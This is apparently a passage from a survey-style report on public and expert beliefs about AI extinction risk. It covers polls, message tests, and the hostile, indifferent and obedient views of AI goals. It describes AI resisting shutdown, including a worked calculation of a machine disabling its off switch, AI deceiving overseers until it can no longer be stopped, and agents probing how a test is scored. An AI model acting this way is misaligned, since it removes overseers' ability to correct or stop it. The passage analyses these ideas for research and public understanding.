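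A poll about superintelligence therefore partly measures how people feel about AI in general. If a survey found that women feared superintelligence more than men did, for example, it would be rash to attribute the difference to superintelligence itself before checking whether women also worried more about scams. In the Clearer Thinking study, demographic traits explained only 8% of the variation in overall concern, so age, income and politics account for little of the difference in how much people worry about AI.

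But the concerns are distinct. A correlation of 0.48 means one concern accounts for about 23% of the variation in another, and part of that will come from people who favour the same end of the scale for every question. Concern about AI suffering correlated with the other concerns but was far lower.

Hoes and Gilardi also ran a factor analysis, and found that catastrophic and present risks formed separate factors. Both results can be right. Mathematical and verbal ability are also separate factors, yet people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. The difference may also come from the questions. Clearer Thinking asked about concern, a feeling that may spread easily from one subject to the next, while Hoes and Gilardi asked what people believed AI could do. Only two or three of Clearer Thinking's 16 items were about distant possibilities, so a separate "distant danger" factor was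 unlikely to appear.

People who worry about extinction also worry more about bias, but this general factor doesn't refute the distraction claim. Anxious people might worry more about everything while each new article on extinction slightly reduced their other worries. Only an experiment like the one with the headlines can rule that out.

### Ranking a danger low and still wanting to ban it

If superintelligence is only the 13th most worrying thing about AI, why do around 60% of people in several polls support prohibiting it?

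Superintelligence ranked 13th, but its average rating was above 2 out of 4, so the typical participant was at least somewhat concerned about it, though more concerned about deepfakes. Worry is also a different measure from support for a policy. People who worry about traffic every day and never think about nuclear waste can still vote against a waste dump near their home. A ban on superintelligence is also easy to support because nobody has to give up anything they use.

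Focus groups in the summer of 2026 showed the same separation. The consultancy Engagious had conservative and liberal men and women turn a dial to register their reactions as they listened to messages about AI. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants in the first round backed six policies, including government testing and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found similar support for controls in a June poll. Voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, although fewer than 65% of voters name AI as a leading worry.

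This explanation is still an inference from different samples. Nobody in the Clearer Thinking study was asked whether superintelligence should be banned, and the pollsters who asked about bans didn't ask people to rank 16 concerns.

### What moves people to act

How people rank the dangers matters to campaigners, because people who agree with a petition don't necessarily sign it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst overall.

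The researchers attribute this to people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth and difficulty relating to something outside their experience, but they didn't test these explanations against one another. Forced choice also measures only how themes compare, so it can show that extinction is a weaker appeal than jobs but not that it is a weak one. Each theme was represented by only three messages, and a single odd sentence about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper openly aims to mobilise the public.

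A British trial with a stronger design produced a similar result for extinction. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. The group's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, had planned eight versions of the text. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong, gives the results as an index: 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. Since the top theme scored exactly 100, the scores are probably relative, in which case 14 doesn't mean that only 14% would act.

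The post may not be fully reliable. It also reports that the Seismic Foundation found that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues describe such concern as steady at around 60%.

Both studies are consistent with people fearing extinction. According to the post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial, and it is easier to be angry about a data centre that raises your electricity bill than about a machine nobody has built. People also have an obvious place to protest against the data centre.

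### Arguments, incidents and the passage of time

A few paragraphs may be too little to change anyone's mind about superintelligence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports surveys taken before and after an hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who argues that building superintelligence would kill everyone, gave a talk, answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies went largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%.

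Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the group's average rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. However, the audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel they ought to agree with him. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study. They didn't ask about present harms, so the results can't show whether worry about distant dangers displaced worry about present ones.

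A real incident may persuade people who are unmoved by arguments. In the first round of focus groups, Engagious quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which conservatives found unconvincing. In August it replaced the quotes with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, and participants began to take catastrophe seriously, comparing the story with *The Terminator* and *2001*. The script had changed in other ways too, and focus groups are small. Most participants had not heard of the attack until then, weeks after it happened, so it is less likely that the attack alone moved September's national polls very far.

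Little is known about how long these effects last. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions only once, and the Harvard audience gave both sets of answers on the same evening. In an experiment on narrow AI, Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv had more than 1,500 workers take tasks from either a human manager or an "AI boss", then asked them weeks later about using AI in public policy. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports that the experience made little difference, while factual information shifted opinion significantly.

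Persuasion on other subjects fades quickly. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers contacted 2,782 people again 5 to 10 months after a conversation that had changed their attitudes. About 14% of the effect remained among those who had talked with an AI, and 5%, too little to detect, among those who had talked with a person. If the Harvard newcomers forgot at the same rates, their 12-point rise would shrink to between half a point and 2 points by the winter. But news coverage is repeated, and an experiment with five headlines can't show what several years of coverage would do.

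## Beliefs about whether a powerful AI would be hostile, indifferent or obedient

The focus groups of August 2026 compared the attack on Hugging Face with *The Terminator*, in which a machine sets out to exterminate people, whereas METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. Evidence that machines feel nothing might comfort someone who fears a machine that hates people, but it should not comfort someone who fears one that pursues its task regardless of them.

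### Four beliefs about a machine's goals

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that words such as "desire" and "resentment" can make the danger seem to depend on a machine becoming like a hostile person. In this debate, a machine's goal is the outcome its actions work towards, whether or not it feels anything. People can hold at least four beliefs about what that outcome would be.

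| Belief | What the machine works towards | Main danger once it is powerful |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | People's welfare | It misjudges what is good for people, or overrules them for their own good |
| Obedient | Whatever its operators tell it to do | Its operators are malicious or careless, or give an order with effects they didn't foresee |
| Indifferent | Something else, without regard for people | It harms people as a side effect |
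| Hostile | Harm to people | It harms them on purpose |

Whether a machine is friendly, obedient, indifferent or hostile hardly matters while it is weak. A hostile machine that controls the heating in one house can cause a cold night before the owner unplugs it. The differences matter more if the machine runs a country's electricity grid and nobody can unplug it. A friendly machine would keep the hospitals supplied. An obedient one would do the same until somebody ordered it to black out a rebellious city. An indifferent one whose only goal was to cut costs might disconnect remote villages because they are expensive to serve, and a hostile one might cut everybody off in the middle of winter.

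People can believe that AI will be obedient without believing that it will be safe. Quinnipiac University found in September 2026 that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who shares that distrust could expect superintelligence to follow every order and fear it for that reason.

### Why indifference could be enough

The case for fearing an indifferent machine rests on two claims. The first, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defends in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could understand that people want to live and still give that fact no weight in its decisions.

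The second claim is that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, as the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because an instrumental goal is one that is useful only as a means to something else. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists several such steps: staying in operation, acquiring resources, becoming more intelligent and keeping one's goals unchanged. For example, a machine that makes paperclips, one that proves theorems and one that looks for a malaria vaccine would all achieve less if somebody switched them off.

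A small calculation shows why no hatred is needed. Suppose that a machine expects to make *V* paperclips if it keeps running. There is a probability *p* that people will switch it off before it makes any, and disabling the switch would use up time and material worth *c* paperclips. Its expected output is then:

leaving the switch alone: (1 − *p*) × *V*

disabling the switch: *V* − *c*

Disabling the switch gives more paperclips whenever *p* × *V* is greater than *c*. If *V* is a million and *p* is 1%, the machine gains by disabling the switch as long as doing so loses fewer than 10,000 paperclips. The formula has no term for anger, fear or people's welfare, and it would be the same if the machine were counting theorems instead of paperclips.

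Swoboda and colleagues describe how this could end in catastrophe. People first fail to specify exactly what they want, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. The machine pursues the goal it was actually given, along with the usual intermediate goals, and becomes far more intelligent than people, perhaps by repeatedly improving itself. When people notice the mistake and try to correct the machine or shut it down, it resists successfully because it plans much better than they do. By then an indifferent machine treats people much as a hostile one would, but only because they are in its way.

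### Where the argument may fail

Some critics doubt that a superintelligence would be indifferent to human values. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who told *El País* in 2024 that she did not believe such a system would fail to care that, for instance, killing everybody is wrong. A defender of Bostrom can reply that a system could understand a value without caring about it, just as a skilled fraudster may understand his victims' feelings without caring about them.

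But this reply shows only that an indifferent superintelligence is possible. Companies train chatbots on human writing and reward them for being helpful, rather than picking their goals at random, which could make something like concern for people much more likely than a fixation on paperclips. Much depends on whether that training would still work in a machine far more capable than its trainers, which nobody has been able to test.

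Even if power would be useful to a machine, the machine will not necessarily seek it. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that resources and continued operation could become useful to a system, but stress that this depends on the system and its constraints. The calculation above applies only to a machine that plans ahead, has a goal that extends beyond its present task and can reach the switch. A translation program whose task ends when it returns the text gains nothing by staying on. A system that could use more resources would also not necessarily have a use for everyone's resources.

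*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of the argument that advanced AI would seek power. It notes that philosophers widely regard this as one of the two most central arguments for existential risk from AI, and contends that the argument should be strong enough to justify the level of political concern. If the challenge succeeds, much of the philosophical case for extinction risk is weaker than governments have assumed, though the danger from misuse would remain.

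Designers may also be able to make obedience worthwhile for the machine. In a 2017 paper called *The Off-Switch Game*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a machine whose goal is to benefit its owner but which is unsure what she wants. Suppose it has a plan with an even chance of being worth +10 or −20 to her. Going ahead has an expected value of −5, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If it lets her decide, and she stops the plan only when it is bad, the expected value is:

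(0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5

The machine does best by leaving her in charge of the switch. This incentive disappears if the machine becomes certain of what she wants, and weakens if she often stops good plans by mistake. It also depends on the designers having succeeded in giving the machine the goal of benefiting her, the step that went wrong for Midas.

Other critics accept that some machines may have bad goals but deny that they would win. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed interviews from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, including one with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. He expects people to have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, which would block the attack as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly, so nobody keeps a decisive lead. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put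 the chance of catastrophe at 99%, compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug.

Sienicki and Sienicki add that serious harm is not the same as extinction. People live in many different places and can adapt, so anyone arguing that AI would cause extinction must also explain why nobody could intervene and why no group would survive. The indifference argument doesn't include these steps. If its two claims are right, though, it removes one reason for feeling safe, the belief that a machine without malice would have no cause to hurt anyone.

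### What the public expects

YouGov's December 2023 survey of how comfortable Britons were with AI at three levels of intelligence also asked how a superintelligence would treat people. For this question, YouGov described a superintelligence as more intellectually capable than even the smartest humans. Among respondents, 42% expected it to treat people poorly and 15% expected it to treat them well.

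The remaining 43% gave some other answer or didn't know. YouGov's article doesn't list the other options, so it is unclear whether any of them resembled indifference. Even an option such as "neither well nor poorly" would not have measured belief in an indifferent AI, because a person who expects such an AI to ruin her life while pursuing some other goal would answer "poorly". The 42% may include people who expect malice, disregard, or an obedient machine with cruel owners.

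YouGov also asked how people would treat an AI that could think or feel like a human. Half of Britons expected people to treat it poorly, and 15% expected them to treat it well. Yet 53% thought that people had a great deal or a fair amount of responsibility to treat an AGI well. Britons were therefore at least as pessimistic about how people would treat AI as about how AI would treat people. Some may expect a superintelligence to treat people as badly as they treat it, which would be a form of hostility. Others may expect whichever side is stronger to mistreat the weaker one.

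American polls have asked more directly about misuse, meaning people using AI to cause harm. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Of those polled, 52% chose humans using AI and 33% chose autonomous agents, while 2% volunteered that neither would happen and 12% gave no opinion.

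Many people seem to have both fears. In the CBS News poll of 2,051 American adults earlier that month, most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use it to do harm. Misuse also filled the top three places in the Clearer Thinking ranking.

Misuse may worry people more because scams that use AI are already common and familiar, so the Quinnipiac result doesn't show that half of Americans think AI will stay obedient. The poll's other option, harm by autonomous agents, doesn't specify the agents' motives. A respondent who chose it could have been thinking of a vengeful robot or of software that deletes a hospital's records while clearing out old files.

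Answers to the misuse question also suggest that people who tell pollsters they fear extinction are not necessarily afraid of machines that rebel. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival and 52% were more concerned about human misuse than about autonomous agents, so at least 25% (73 + 52 − 100) must have been in both groups. Some of them may expect a dictator or terrorist to use an obedient machine to end humanity.

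### Why some Americans rejected the extinction warning

People's explanations in their own words can show what they believe about a machine's motives without a list of answers to choose from. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans on Prolific whether they agreed with a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents also briefly explained their answers.

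One researcher then assigned themes to the comments of the 342 people who disagreed, and another checked and recoded the comments. A comment could have several themes, so the percentages add up to more than 100%. The number of people in each row is approximate, calculated from the percentage.

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | People |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% | 123 |
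| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI is not capable of harm, for example because it isn't sentient, intelligent or autonomous enough | 5.0% | 17 |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 10 |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | 2 |

Most of these people were not making a claim about a machine's goals. Those who gave priority to other issues often thought it excessive to put AI alongside nuclear war. The statement invited this response by naming two other dangers. Rethink Priorities points out that someone could reject the comparison and still support action on AI.

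People below the group's median age raised other priorities much more often than those above it (43.3% against 27.8%). The older people were somewhat more likely to deny that AI would cause extinction (28.4% against 19.1%), but that difference was barely statistically significant. The researchers had not planned either comparison in advance.

Those who said "not yet" often treated AI's present weakness as enough to settle the matter. One person had written a school or college paper in 1984 about AI destroying humanity and noted that it hadn't happened in the 39 years since. Another couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. The researchers were struck that so many respondents saw no need to add that AI would stay weak, or that there would be time to react if it didn't. Perhaps the respondents took those points for granted. The objection is weaker now, since the assistants that people judged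 in 2023 were far less capable than the agents of 2026.

One of the 80 people who denied that AI would cause extinction was still worried about AI, and thought that governments using it on their own citizens were a much greater danger than a rogue machine. Three years later, most of Quinnipiac's respondents with an opinion also considered governments the greater danger.

Only about 30 people cited human control as a reason for disagreeing, and about 17 cited AI's lack of capability, or roughly 3% and 2% of everyone surveyed. These figures don't measure how many people hold each belief, because people answering an open question write only what comes to mind and seems worth typing, and the researchers did not code comments from those who agreed with the statement. The sample was also unweighted, and those who disagreed had a median age of 30.

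### "No feelings, so no motive"

The few comments on control and incapacity are directly relevant to the indifference argument. One respondent thought AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over because AIs "don't experience actual emotion". Others said that AI has no consciousness, or that it can't be dangerous until it becomes "free-thinking".

The reply that a machine has no feelings is a good answer to the fear of hostility, because hatred, revenge and wounded pride all seem to require feelings. It fails against the fear of indifference. The paperclip machine disables its off switch because *p* × *V* is greater than *c*, and it can calculate this without feeling anything.

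One respondent gave AI's having "no conscience" as a reason not to believe in catastrophe. This is reassuring only if anything without a conscience also has no motive for harm. People don't usually find a lack of conscience reassuring in a human being, and a lack of feeling might even make a machine more dangerous, because it could not feel pity. In experiments, people found a computer that could feel more unsettling than one that could plan, which suggests that the association of feeling with danger, or at least with unease, is quite widespread.

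Respondents who said that AI lacks autonomy came closer to answering the indifference argument. That argument doesn't apply to a system that has no lasting goals or can't act on them, whether or not it has feelings. But companies are now selling agents precisely because they can act with little direction, which weakens this answer.

Several respondents wrote that a machine does only what its programmers tell it to do. But perfect obedience doesn't protect against a bad instruction, as Midas found when his wish came true exactly as he stated it. Modern AI systems also learn most of their behaviour from data rather than from rules that programmers write line by line. One respondent argued that companies clearly have control because their chatbots refuse illegal or sexual requests. Another asked why nobody could just shut off the computer. Rethink Priorities regards many of these comments as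 misunderstandings, but the question about shutting off the computer is fair, and experts disagree about the answer.

Correcting such beliefs might not change anyone's mind about the risk. The researchers caution that people may not know why they hold an opinion, and may make up a reason when asked for one. For example, a man who finds the idea of killer AI ridiculous might explain that computers have no emotions. If a friend convinces him that a machine could be dangerous without emotions, he may reply that somebody would pull the plug, and then bring up climate change. The lack of emotions may never have been his real reason, or he may have several sincere reasons, any one of which would be enough for him. To find out which reasons matter, researchers have to rebut one of them for a randomly chosen group and see whether that group's opinion of the risk changes.

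### Experts who see a tool and experts who see an agent

People who build AI disagree in much the same way, so misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts, most of them academics, how much they agreed with nine statements about AGI. Field defined AGI as AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

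| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

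Experts who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two, and Field calls this the "controllable tool" view of AI. The last two statements also went together, and he calls that the "uncontrollable agent" view. The first view is a belief in obedience and the second is close to the indifference argument, so neither involves hostility. One expert said the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in films.

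Field's phrase "two distinct world views" makes the division sound sharper than it is, because he found correlations between beliefs, not two separate groups of people. Since 43% of the experts thought the risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with a statement from each side. Someone who thinks the danger is real but exaggerated could reasonably agree with both.

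Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Only 21% of the experts said they knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The gap was smaller for instrumental convergence, where 29% of those who knew the idea well expected AIs to be mere tools, compared with 41% of the others. So few people knew the idea well that this difference could easily be due to chance.

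The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field recruited most of his safety researchers through a fellowship in AI safety, so their knowledge and their concern are both tied to their work. Only seven of them seem to have answered, because their average ratings on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh to two decimals, such as 1.29 and 4.71. Only about a tenth of the experts he invited took part.

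Still, half the experts expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, although most of them knew little about the standard argument for this. They may have worked the idea out themselves or got it from the same films the public has seen.

Beliefs about control were also related to preferences about policy. Experts who wanted AGI soon gave the statement about turning AI off an average rating of 3.4 out of 5, while those who thought nobody should ever build AGI gave it 1.8. These results are not directly comparable with the 8.8% of Rethink Priorities' objectors who mentioned control, because Field asked everyone about the idea, whereas Rethink Priorities counted only people who raised it themselves. Still, the 35% who endorsed the idea when asked suggests that an open question can miss many people who hold the belief.

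The podcast interviews point to a similar source of disagreement. Koçak and colleagues used several language models to extract 209 conclusions about existential risk from the interviews, along with the reasons for each. Of these conclusions, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about cause and effect. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a random sample, but if the finding holds more widely, experts who dismiss the danger care as much about humanity as those who warn of it, but expect machines to remain manageable.

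### Measuring fear of a deceptive machine

Most surveys measure concern about AI as a whole, or use the same scale for every kind of AI. In a 2018 study of 325 people, the psychologists Benjamin Wissing and Marc-André Reinhard measured the perceived risks of narrow AI and AGI separately. For narrow AI, they asked about risks that earlier research had found worried the public. For AGI, they asked participants to rate how plausible and how probable they found scenarios from Bostrom's book in which a machine deceives people.

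The scenarios depend on the idea that a machine becomes more likely to deceive as it becomes more intelligent. A machine with goals that its makers would reject has a reason to behave well while they can switch it off, and to stop once they can't. People could then mistake an indifferent or hostile machine for an obedient one, and a long record of good behaviour would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

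Wissing and Reinhard studied whether these judgements are affected by the "dark triad" of personality traits, which are Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism and psychopathy. Machiavellianism and psychopathy helped predict how risky people thought narrow AI was, even after the researchers accounted for five broad personality traits such as extraversion. Among people who said they knew something about machine learning, the dark traits were related to the perceived risk of AGI.

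One possible explanation is that manipulative people assume others are manipulative too, and extend the assumption to machines. But the survey was taken at a single point in time, so it can't show that personality caused the judgements. The relationship was also reported for only one subgroup, which makes it more likely to be a fluke than if it held for everybody.

The two measures don't show which kind of AI people fear more, since one covers everyday risks and the other covers the likelihood of particular stories. The AGI questions also don't separate hostility from indifference, because a hostile machine and an indifferent one would both have a reason to lie. Even so, the study asked people to judge a specific way a powerful machine might go wrong, which is more informative than asking whether AGI worries them.

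### Changing what people believe about motives

It is still unclear whether changing people's beliefs about a machine's motives would change how risky they think it is. Researchers could test this directly by describing a superintelligence with the same abilities and the same job to everyone, varying only a sentence that says it cares about people, obeys its operators, is indifferent to people or wants to harm them, and then asking how likely a disaster is. If people accept the argument that an indifferent machine can be as dangerous as a hostile one, they should give the two similar ratings. If they think that danger requires malice, they should rate the indifferent machine about as safe as the obedient one.

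The closest experiments didn't directly vary what people believed a powerful AI would do. In one, American participants saw robots as more threatening after learning that the robots could disregard commands, but they weren't told what the robots would do instead. In another, Field gave experts different texts to read, including a summary of the case for concern by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and, as a baseline, a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. The readings had no clear effect, but only 87 people, divided among four texts, reached the final part of the survey.

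Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms affects people's views. Between January and May 2026, Americans on Prolific answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages about AI. After the researchers removed people who failed a reading test, 815 remained. Some participants read about language models and others about recommendation systems, such as Netflix's. For each technology, one version used human-like language, such as saying that nobody fully understands how the language models "think", and the other referred to mechanisms instead.

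The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The combined results favoured "no effect" for 12 of 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control of AI, but the result on loss of control was inconclusive for language models alone.

This is only indirect evidence about motives. A machine that "thinks" and "decides" has something like a mind, but the texts didn't suggest that it wished anybody harm or would ignore people's interests. The researchers also deliberately chose neutral articles. The results do suggest that a few human-like verbs are not enough to make people picture a machine with dangerous goals.

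The content of the reading mattered more. A separate group of 97 people read excerpts that warned of catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The data on testing were about 37 times as probable if opinions had changed as if they hadn't, and for the effect on society the ratio was over 147,000. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the excerpts changed people's views on losing control. The questions about control differed before and after the reading, which may have hidden a real change.

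Reading the warnings may also have led people to describe a chatbot in more human terms, which would fit the idea that talk of danger makes people imagine a machine with a will of its own. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this effect strong, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, and elsewhere in the paper they call a factor of 2.9 weak.

The Harvard event of March 2026 produced larger changes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 96% of respondents agreed afterwards that existential risk from AI should be a global priority. People whose estimates of the risk rose more also tended to become more confident in those estimates, with a correlation of 0.29. But Soares and Kestin covered the whole dispute in one evening, so nobody can tell whether listeners changed their minds about what a superintelligence would want, how soon it might arrive or whether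 anyone could stop it.
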